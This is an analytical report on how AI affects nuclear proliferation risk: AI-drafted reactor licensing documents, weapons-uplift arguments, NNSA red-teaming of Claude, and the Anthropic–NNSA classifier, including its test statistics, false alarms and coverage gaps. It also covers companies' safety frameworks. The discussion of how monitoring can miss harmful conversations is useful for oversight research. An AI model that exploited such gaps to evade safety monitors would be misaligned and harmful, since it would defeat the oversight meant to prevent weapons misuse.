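Developers reply that people remain responsible for the documents. According to OODA Loop, Nelli Babayan of Microsoft said the company's tool is "created for human refinement" and that a person can edit every section. Developers also have a real problem to solve, since recent major licensing efforts have taken hundreds of thousands of staff hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2025).

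The laboratory then tested Microsoft's tool. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool wrote one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real Idaho test facility. The researchers supplied design documents and engineering calculations, and the tool retrieved relevant passages from them to write each section. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter.

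The analysts estimated that the draft would save about half the time of writing by hand, though nobody timed the work. They also found serious mistakes in the chapter: it included emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other types of reactor, and it listed 600 megawatts of power for a facility that can host at most 20. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between AI agents.

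The age of the model probably explains many of these errors. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because the government's cloud service had not yet approved newer ones. Sinha Roy and colleagues also tested newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude on one section of the chapter. The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second. Microsoft's tool wrote 10,500, while both chatbots gave the correct figure. Microsoft's tool averaged 2.5 for quality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for ChatGPT and 5 for Claude. These scores are only a rough guide because they cover a single section.

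In another trial, the start-up Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to turn a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that Gordian produced the 208-page document in one day, while a team typically needs four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert who reviewed the document considered it about what one would expect of a first draft. Gordian had some difficulty distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, an important difference in licensing. The one-day figure also excludes the time experts spent writing Gordian's detailed instructions and checking the result.

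These trials are good evidence that AI can quickly produce a useful first draft. Neither team measured how long a finished application would take, or reported checking whether the documents met IAEA inspectors' needs.

The regulator, the NRC, is using AI too. Its list of possible uses includes reviewing licence renewals, power increases at existing reactors, and repeat versions of advanced reactors. Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, says AI is already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). But she told FedScoop that most of the NRC's uses were still pilots, so the time saved probably comes from a few uses.

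The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of the new rules. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that licensing took the small-reactor company NuScale seven years and cost $500 million, around 2020. The executive order now allows a year and a half, whether or not AI is good enough to help. In October 2026 the NRC also finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Earlier in the year it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls possibly the most consequential in a generation.

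People may also have a smaller role in future than the developers' replies suggest. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that Energy Department official Rian Bahran has presented slides on AI-controlled power plants that would need human intervention less than 5% of the time in normal operation.

### Safeguards by design

Time pressure can also affect how easy a plant is to inspect. "Safeguards by design" means planning for IAEA inspections before construction begins. Engineers can leave clear views for cameras, fit doors and valves that inspectors can seal, and put measuring points where nuclear material flows. These features cost little to include during design, but adding them later may mean stopping production or cutting into radioactive pipework.

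The IAEA has been encouraging companies to do this. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, announced a training day on safeguards for new reactor designs at the agency's November symposium. According to Xinhua, when the symposium opened, the agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, listed closer work with industry and regulators on plant design as one of the agency's advances since 2022.

AI could make this planning easier, for example through a digital twin, a computer model of a particular plant that engineers update with data from the real one. Before construction, designers could simulate the removal of nuclear material by various paths and check whether the planned instruments would detect it. Once the plant was running, inspectors could compare the twin's predicted flows of material with the measured flows. *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, the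 US National Academies' announcement of a webinar on 22 October 2026, suggests using digital twins to evaluate designs before construction. The organisers also planned to discuss the risks of relying on AI in security-sensitive work.

One risk is that a state could falsify both its declaration and the data for the digital twin, which the plant's operator would normally supply. The two would then agree even though both were false, so inspectors would still need their own measurements. A digital twin also describes the plant in detail, so its owner would have to protect it from theft.

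A simpler job for licensing tools would be to check designs against the IAEA's guidance. Gordian already identifies information missing from an NRC application, and a similar tool could do this check at the same time. But the developer has to ask for it, and a company with a deadline will put the regulator's requirements first. In the United States, these may involve little about IAEA inspection, because the IAEA applies safeguards only to selected facilities in nuclear-weapon states. If the company later exports the design to a non-nuclear-weapon state, all the nuclear material in the plant will come under safeguards, and the customer may have to pay for changes that would have been cheap at the start.

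Verma and Williams add that safety, security and safeguards can conflict. An extra opening for an inspector's instrument, for example, might leak radioactive material. They also fear that AI will erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers, who would be less able to notice such conflicts.

### Weighing the two routes

There is little evidence for the direct route beyond a study of one centrifuge part and plausible extrapolation from how other industries use AI. For now, AI seems most likely to help states that already enrich uranium do so a little faster. A much simpler enrichment method would be far more dangerous, and would justify a new assessment even if it existed only in a laboratory.

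The evidence that reactor building is expanding, and that AI companies are helping to pay for it, is much stronger than the evidence that this expansion leads to weapons. A new reactor in the United States does not create a new nuclear-weapon state, and a country can want nuclear power for reasons unrelated to AI. CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion article, argues that the AI boom gives governments "the perfect cover" to build enrichment and reprocessing plants, but it offers no evidence that any government has used the boom this way.

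Whether the expansion makes weapons material easier to get depends mostly on which countries acquire fuel plants and what inspections they accept. The planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, and does not include the Additional Protocol, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026). Grossi, the IAEA's head, has defended the agreement's inspection terms. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Before 1991, Iraq also admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it pursued a weapon elsewhere. American lawmakers have not yet approved the Saudi agreement and could still insist on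 the protocol.

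## Can general-purpose AI models help someone develop a nuclear weapon?

Most AI tools in nuclear research do one job for people who already run laboratories or power plants. General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are available to almost anyone and can discuss every part of a weapons project, from physics to purchasing. They could probably help a state that already has fissile material build a weapon sooner, but would be far less help to anyone without it. Both judgements rest more on reasoning than on experiments, because the most relevant test results are secret.

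### Why models might replace experts

For several years technology leaders have warned governments that public AI tools could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, as Bajema and Zarka note in *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025). For nuclear weapons, the argument has four steps:

1. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, and models have learned it along with the rest of the scientific literature.
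2. Models can apply this science to a user's own problem. They do calculations, write simulation code and explain how work in one discipline affects another.
3. A weapons programme could therefore manage with fewer specialists, whom it would otherwise have to train for years or recruit abroad.
4. Because a model can answer questions while the work is going on, it could also pass on tacit knowledge. A technician might describe a part that keeps failing, and the model would suggest likely causes, as an experienced colleague would.

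Few people dispute that the basic science is public. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that even before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists knew that the bomb had no single "secret" that could stop others from building one. The details of design and machining were complex, but a determined state could work them out. Many of those details are still classified, so models probably contain much less information about them than about the general physics.

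It is less clear how far a model can replace a specialist. Libya bought expertise from A.Q. Khan's network, and a good model might have given its engineers some of the same explanations for almost nothing. But the network also sold equipment, which a model cannot supply, and Libya still failed to produce fissile material. Most of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge.

### Stewart's objection

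Ian Stewart heads the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. He thinks AI will not help states to develop nuclear weapons that they could not build without it. According to Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), he told a webinar that this is because software cannot "magic up" fissile material and nobody has shown that a chatbot can pass on the tacit knowledge that weaponization requires.

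A nuclear weapon physically requires fissile material, and better software will not change that. Panda notes that governments have put more effort into controlling this material than into guarding any one piece of knowledge. If AI models spread knowledge of weapons physics more widely, they weaken the barrier that governments have relied on less.

Even so, a general-purpose model might help people produce plutonium sooner. An enrichment or reprocessing plant is a big engineering project, with pumps that fail, suppliers that deliver late and new staff who need training. General-purpose models help with problems like these in other industries, and would presumably help here too. Stewart's claim is also about whether a state could build a weapon at all, not whether AI would let it build one faster or with fewer people.

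His point about tacit knowledge is weaker because it rests on a lack of evidence. One good experiment could overturn it, but very few people can run one.

### What specialists expect

Bajema and Zarka reached a conclusion similar to Stewart's after a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department. They interviewed specialists, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the main nuclear questions, which covered the next five to ten years.

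Most respondents thought AI could help with simulation and other design work if good data was available. They expected smaller gains in manufacturing, and doubted that AI-assisted 3D printing would be of much use for the most sensitive parts. Overall, they saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps capable programmes go faster but does little to help weak ones catch up. Bajema and Zarka give three main reasons:

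- Fissile material still takes huge facilities and a lot of money.
- Detailed design data is secret, so public models have had little chance to learn from it.
- Models make mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

Many of the experts they interviewed added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not carry out the answers.

A weapons programme might also see no need for AI, according to the study, because scientists solved many of the problems decades ago by conventional methods, which a cautious programme may prefer. This is a good argument against spending heavily on a custom model, but a weaker one against using a general-purpose model, which costs little and which engineers may consult as routinely as a search engine.

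These informed opinions deserve some weight, but they are not measurements. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and they answered before the models of 2026 existed. Forecasts about nuclear programmes also have a mixed record. Panda recalls that American intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb differed widely, and that President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had succeeded well after their first test in 1949.

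The experts who agree are also not entirely independent of each other. Bajema works at the same research centre as Stewart. That centre helped to found the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which published the study and later co-hosted workshops with the AI industry on nuclear risks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Can a conversation pass on tacit knowledge?

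Tacit knowledge includes at least two kinds of skill, diagnosing problems and working by hand, and models are likely to be much better at the first. A welding manual gives the right temperature and speed, but an experienced welder also judges the work by how the metal looks and sounds, and may be able to say why a weld cracked. A model can learn much about why welds fail from books, repair logs and online discussions, but a steady hand comes only from practice.

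Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record some of what experts know and suggest ways to fix a problem, but they say it cannot replicate dexterity, intuition or the ability to improvise. AI might even create a need for new tacit knowledge, since teams have to learn how to work with it.

A model cannot replace hands-on skill, but good advice from one can help people acquire that skill faster. Suppose a workshop normally needs 40 attempts to make a difficult part, and a model's suggestions cut that to 20. The staff still have to make those 20 attempts with real equipment and materials, but they finish in half the time.

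Biology offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic already treats several of its Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. It therefore focused its tests of Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, on the harder question of whether the model could replace very specialised experts in a well-resourced team. However, most of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka had consulted earlier thought AI did not fundamentally change the biological risk from less-skilled groups.

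Anthropic may have acted out of caution, so its decision does not prove the specialists wrong. Biology also suits AI better than nuclear technology does. It has a large commercial industry, plenty of digital data and widely available equipment, while nuclear technology is slow-moving, expensive and heavily regulated. Still, the decision is a reason not to assume that the need for practical skill will always keep beginners out.

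A better test would directly measure how much a model helps. Researchers could give engineers an unfamiliar but harmless job, such as repairing a complex vacuum system, and randomly assign some to use a model and the others to use only ordinary tools.

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with ordinary tools

A trial could compare how many engineers complete a practical task unrelated to weapons with and without a model. If 55% finished with the model and 30% without it, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. The trial would show whether a model can pass on practical engineering skill in general. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with nuclear weapons in mind. Until someone does, Stewart is right that there is no evidence that models transfer this skill, but there is also little evidence that they don't.

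### What the public tests measured

OpenAI ran the best-known public tests in 2024, on a model called o1. Its system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, describes tests with 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 on expert knowledge. Nine screened experts also took part.

A model that does badly on multiple-choice tests is unlikely to be much help to a weapons engineer. A high score is weaker evidence that a model would help, because people on a real project have no list of answers to choose from. They have to work out what to ask, notice when something is wrong and get the equipment to work.

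The number of questions also limits how precise the results are. A model that could answer 70% of all such expert questions would usually score between 60% and 80% on a set of 87, and between about 64% and 76% on a set of 222. A small improvement from one model to the next could therefore be due to chance.

Experts can ask open questions and follow them up, which is closer to how someone would use a model. But experts already know the subject, so their sessions are weak evidence of how far a beginner would get. The panel of nine is also small, so it could miss a real effect. If a model were a real help to one expert in five, there would be about a 13% chance that a panel of nine included none of the experts it helped.

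The o1 tests are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI has released far stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has no separate category for nuclear weapons. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement, and the more serious "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

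None of these ratings can substitute for a nuclear rating, because a model might be excellent at designing proteins and poor at nuclear engineering, or the reverse. The lack of a nuclear category also does not mean that OpenAI has found the model safe in this respect. The company may think that the need for fissile material keeps the risk low, or that it cannot test the risk properly by itself.

### Testing in secret

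To grade a model's answers about weapon design, a company needs to know the correct ones, which may be classified. A tester without security clearance may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. American law treats weapon-design information as secret from the moment it is created, so even writing a realistic test could produce classified information.

One solution is to let the government do the testing. In April 2024, specialists at NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

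Unlike outside testers, the agency's staff can compare a model's answers with real weapons knowledge. But Anthropic did not disclose the findings. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations, which would help those doing similar tests but not the public. Anthropic and the agency later built a filter to detect worrying nuclear conversations, but the filter's existence does not show how much a model could help.

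The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report would reveal which of the model's answers were correct. The agency could still publish an overall judgement, such as whether a model helped engineers more than a search engine would. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the opinions of people who either have not seen the results or cannot discuss them. The models in the pilot are also long out of date.

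### Does the objection survive the models of late 2026?

Some of the arguments against worrying are out of date. Bajema and Zarka rely heavily on two limits: models give false but plausible answers, and AI needs large amounts of relevant training data. Both suggest that a model can do little more than repeat or rearrange what others have written. Models have since gone well beyond that. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That month Mowshowitz mentioned, without yet assessing it, a proof obtained through Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Models now also carry out long research tasks on their own, so a user no longer has to break a project into simple questions.

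Bajema and Zarka anticipated some of this. They wrote that if models matched human knowledge in every field, AI might start to advance science by itself and reduce the tacit knowledge that weapons work requires. Robots that could do delicate physical tasks would have a similar effect. Models have moved a long way towards the scientific abilities Bajema and Zarka described, so their study's conclusions about knowledge need revisiting.

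Mathematics is a special case, however, because a computer can check a proof at almost no cost, so a model can produce thousands of wrong proofs before finding a correct one. An engineer building a physical device learns that a calculation was wrong only when an experiment fails, and each experiment takes time, equipment and materials. For a nuclear weapon, some of the most useful data comes from past explosions, and governments keep it secret. Participants at the February 2026 meeting that led to the Federation of American Scientists' publication also described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can guide someone through difficult workshop tasks.

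Better models strengthen the argument that AI can replace scarce experts, but they do not remove the need for fissile material. Even a model that can prove new theorems cannot enrich uranium, so its user still has to build a plant or take material from somewhere else. The difficulty of obtaining this material is the main reason most weapons programmes have failed.

### Which states would gain most?

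Specialists disagree about this. In another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that AI could speed up weapon design but needs a lot of data on how weapons perform. The United States has the most data, so it would gain the most, and Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. Long names China as a possible exception to this pattern. It has money and computers but a smaller record of tests, and it could improve its designs very quickly if it obtained performance data or resumed full-scale testing. Long sees little effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

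Bajema and Zarka also say that states with strong expertise would gain the most. Yet an appendix to their study suggests that AI could matter more for countries new to nuclear weapons, because established powers have already refined their designs. The two views are compatible if they refer to different gains, since an established power might get a better warhead while a newcomer might get its first. The newcomer's gain matters more for proliferation.

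Long's argument about data is also more convincing for advanced warheads than for a first weapon. The United States had no test results to learn from when it designed its first bombs. A shortage of data would keep a newcomer from copying a modern warhead but would not by itself rule out a simpler weapon. The main obstacle for most newcomers is a lack of nuclear material.

Much therefore depends on whether a state already has a fuel cycle, meaning the plants that make and process nuclear fuel, including enrichment or reprocessing. Suppose that a state works on the material and the weapon at the same time, and has its first bomb when the slower of the two is finished. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

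| | State starting out | State with a fuel cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get the material | 8 years | 1 year |
| Time to develop the weapon | 4 years | 4 years |
| First bomb without AI | 8 years | 4 years |
| First bomb if AI halves the weapon work | 8 years | 2 years |
| First bomb if AI also cuts the material work by a quarter | 6 years | 2 years |

Faster weapon design makes no difference to the state starting out. It gains only if AI helps with the plant, so ordinary engineering advice may matter more to it than knowledge of weapons physics. That help might be modest. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could be useful for solving problems in enrichment, but expected the complexity of the process and a lack of data to limit its usefulness. The state would still have to get equipment that export controls cover.

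A state with a fuel cycle has the material within reach, so its main obstacle is weaponization. An AI model could check calculations, look for errors in code and help a small team cover many specialities, and a smaller team would make the project easier to keep secret. But such a state probably already has capable physicists and engineers, so AI might save much less than half the time. They would also still have to do experiments, because a good simulation does not guarantee that a device will work.

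Safeguards already allow for part of this risk, because the IAEA assumes in its conversion times that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. AI help with those parts would therefore not make the estimates too long, but it would make it more likely that a state has the parts ready. Governments that now count on a state needing a year or more of weapons work after it takes the nuclear material might have much less time to respond.

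### Could a small group use AI to build a bomb?

A terrorist group or a lone individual cannot realistically build an enrichment plant, and would have to steal or buy fissile material. The chance of success is roughly

chance of a bomb = chance of getting the material × chance of building a weapon with it

Suppose, again for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and a 1 in 10 chance of building a weapon from it. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model raised the group's chance of building the weapon to 4 in 10, the overall chance would rise to 4 in 10,000. That is still very small, but it is four times as high, and a nuclear explosion in a city would be so destructive that the increase could matter. Better protection of the material would cancel the increase if it cut the group's chance of getting the material to 1 in 4,000, which would return the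 overall chance to 1 in 10,000.

A group would also have to want a nuclear weapon enough to spend years on it. Bajema and Zarka point out that conventional weapons are much easier to get and use. The experts they interviewed thought analysts tend to overestimate how original attackers are, since most attackers stick to methods that have worked before. AI makes some tasks easier, but it does not give a group a reason to choose a nuclear weapon over easier options.

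The more immediate concern is that AI could help with the theft itself, or with an attack on a nuclear plant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading AI companies, held workshops with the Vienna center in 2025 on the security of civilian nuclear sites. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), experts at the workshops considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that released a lot of radiation. They thought AI would mostly speed up existing threats to facilities rather than create new ones.

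A general-purpose AI model might help someone attack a nuclear site in three ways. It could piece together public information about the site to find weaknesses, help attackers plan, or write convincing false messages to deceive staff or recruit an insider. All three depend on information, and nuclear operators have long published a good deal about safety and operations. In the past, people often had to request documents and read them one by one, which gave sites some unintended protection. AI removes much of that effort.

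Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This makes success very unlikely, but it also means that small amounts of help with each layer compound. If four layers each stop 90% of attackers, 1 attacker in 10,000 gets past all four. If AI helped enough that each layer stopped only 80%, 16 in 10,000 would. AI would not help equally with every layer, though, because a model can help deceive a guard or break into a computer but cannot weaken a thick concrete wall.

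The digital layers deserve the most attention. Operators often keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks, which protects them from many attacks but not from an insider. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated "Critical" for cybersecurity ten months after the Forum published its findings, so those findings may understate the danger. Bajema and Zarka also warn that as weapons programmes digitise more of their secrets, attackers could use AI to steal them. Stolen design data would be valuable to a state that already had the material, and would partly undo the advantage Long thinks established powers have.

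The Frontier Model Forum concludes that, because obtaining nuclear material is the main obstacle, it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. This would suit AI companies, since others would do much of the work. It is still sensible advice for preventing theft, because good security protects material whether or not the thieves use AI. But the workshops did not cover weapons development, partly because so much of the information is classified. Site security also cannot stop a government from using its own material, which is the case where a capable model could help most.

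## How well do AI companies' controls on nuclear misuse work?

Developer controls are the steps AI companies take to stop misuse of their models, including testing, refusals, monitoring and limits on access. They matter more where security at nuclear sites cannot help. The best-documented control aimed at nuclear weapons is a classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. It caught most harmful requests in tests, but the tests were too small to show how often it would wrongly flag legitimate researchers. Companies' written policies mostly give nuclear risk lower priority than biological risk, and their monitoring does not cover models that people run on their own computers.

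### How Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier

In August 2025, after NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic announced a classifier, which is a program that sorts content into categories. This one looks for conversations about developing nuclear weapons, and Anthropic compares it to a spam filter.

Neither side could show the other its most useful data. NNSA knew which questions would worry a weapons specialist, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic had real conversations, but it had to protect its users' privacy. They got around this in five steps:

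1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff use it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using examples from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.
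5. Anthropic put the classifier to work on part of Claude's real traffic.

This is a clever way to use secret knowledge without publishing it. But outsiders cannot see the list or the prompts, so they cannot tell whether the harmful examples were subtle or obvious.

### What the test results show

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign.

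These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The only mistakes were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. About 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it was 300, about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and only about 80 were benign.

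Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰. With a true rate of 1%, it would still get a perfect score about 45% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%, so by the usual statistical standard the test rules out only rates above that. The detection rate is better established because there were more harmful prompts. Allowing for chance, it probably lies between about 91% and 97%.

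Both ranges assume that the artificial prompts resemble what people really type. Anthropic found that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". The results would also overstate the classifier's performance if the final test reused prompts that were used to refine it.

The classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East got more people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's system also summarises and reviews flagged conversations in groups, and this step correctly identified these as harmless.

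In real use, the classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since testers' prompts are probably easier to spot than those of someone trying to look innocent. Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were.

### What false alarms mean for nuclear researchers

Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but in real use nearly everyone who asks about nuclear science has a good reason. Even a low rate of false alarms can then produce far more false alarms than real detections. If *r* is the share of conversations that are harmful, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful is

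0.948*r* ÷ [0.948*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations is harmful. Out of a million conversations, 100 would be harmful and the classifier would catch about 95 of them:

| False-alarm rate | Benign conversations flagged | Flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
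| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

All four rates are consistent with Anthropic's perfect score on benign prompts. A flag from the classifier would be a useless reason to block someone at the rate in the table's top row, but a very good one at the rate in the bottom row.

A reactor engineer who had 1,000 nuclear conversations with Claude in a year would trigger 37 false alarms at the highest rate and one at 0.1%. But the alarms would not be spread evenly across researchers, because some civilian work resembles weapons work far more than a question about cooling pumps does. Designing capsules for inertial fusion uses much of the same physics as designing weapons, and a proliferator would also want to calculate how much plutonium a fusion plant could make, as Ball and colleagues did. Researchers who do this kind of work, including some who mean to help inspectors,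 could face many more false alarms than the average suggests.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Refusing to answer or closing the account stops legitimate work, but if the company sends the conversation for a further check, the user may never notice. Suppose a second check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. In the worst row of the table, this would leave about 370 innocent conversations and 90 harmful ones, so about one in five of the remaining cases would deserve attention, a proportion human reviewers could manage.

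A larger test would remove much of the uncertainty. If a control handled about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, that would show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Fusion and reactor laboratories could supply realistic questions, including difficult ones.

The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, but a weapons project would need many conversations, which would give the classifier more chances to flag one. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing three harmful conversations in a row would be about 1 in 7,000. In practice the chance would be higher, because a classifier that misclassifies one of a user's questions will probably misclassify similar ones. At launch, the classifier also monitored only part of Claude's traffic. If it monitored a tenth of all conversations, it would catch at most about a tenth of the harmful ones, however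 accurate it was.

The classifier would probably never flag requests for the ordinary engineering advice that might most help a state without fissile material, because they look like requests from engineers at any other factory. Flagging all such requests would overwhelm the system with false positives.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and co-author of *Fission for Algorithms*, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier has anything to protect. Gault (2025) reported her criticism in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help to build a bomb as "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter against revealing nuclear secrets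 is pointless if Claude was never trained on them. On this view, the project makes models look more powerful than they are.

Anthropic replies that it builds such protections in advance for risks that future models may bring. In its announcement, it also cited models' growing ability as the reason to keep watching for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

Khlaaf is probably right that public models contain few weapon secrets. But a model can be useful without them, and models have become much better at applying public physics since her criticism. Her assumption that models have had no access to secret data would also become weaker if companies gave AI providers data from sensitive facilities, a danger similar to one she and Guerra raised in their report.

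The classifier could also be useful even if Claude were no help in building a nuclear weapon, because someone who repeatedly asks how to build one may be a person the authorities should know about. Khlaaf's criticism of the evidence does hold, though. A classifier's ability to recognise harmful questions doesn't show whether the answers would have been dangerous. NNSA's tests are relevant to that question, but their findings are secret, so Anthropic cannot publicly prove her wrong.

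### OpenAI's framework

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger controls.

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version, tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, kept biological and chemical threats in a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of research categories.

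The change affects what OpenAI commits to do. OpenAI measures tracked abilities for each major release and will not release a model that crosses a threshold until it has strong enough protections. For a research category, it promises only to study the threat, develop ways to measure it and share summaries where feasible. If a model showed serious nuclear ability, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen protections in consultation with the US government.

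OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. AI must plausibly be able to cause the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must also be severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not track nuclear risk, and since a nuclear explosion is obviously severe, the risk must fail another criterion, most likely measurability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and also requires fissile material and specialised equipment.

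Those are good reasons to think the risk is lower than in biology, where a small group could do more of the work itself, but they are weaker reasons for not tracking it. A company that cannot measure a risk doesn't know that it is small, and NNSA can measure it for the company.

The 2026 document includes nuclear threats under a general heading, but its tiers are hard to apply to them. A model reaches the second tier only if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the examples for the third tier are also biological. If the tiers are read literally, a model could become highly capable at nuclear engineering and stay in the bottom tier.

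OpenAI's 2025 definition of nuclear risk covers help that speeds up a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That includes a secret programme or a theft, but arguably leaves out breakout, in which a state makes its weapons material openly.

OpenAI may soon change its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September.

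### Anthropic's framework and automated research

Anthropic moved in a similar direction after briefly setting a threshold that suited nuclear risk fairly well. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

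The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has one threshold for AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Neither covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic deals with nuclear threats in a separate compliance framework, which it wrote to meet a legal requirement.

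The same policy's threshold for automated research could matter more for fusion and fission. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The policy's examples include energy, weapons development, robotics and AI itself.

For now, however, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if one year brings as much AI progress as two years would have at the earlier pace and automation is a likely cause.

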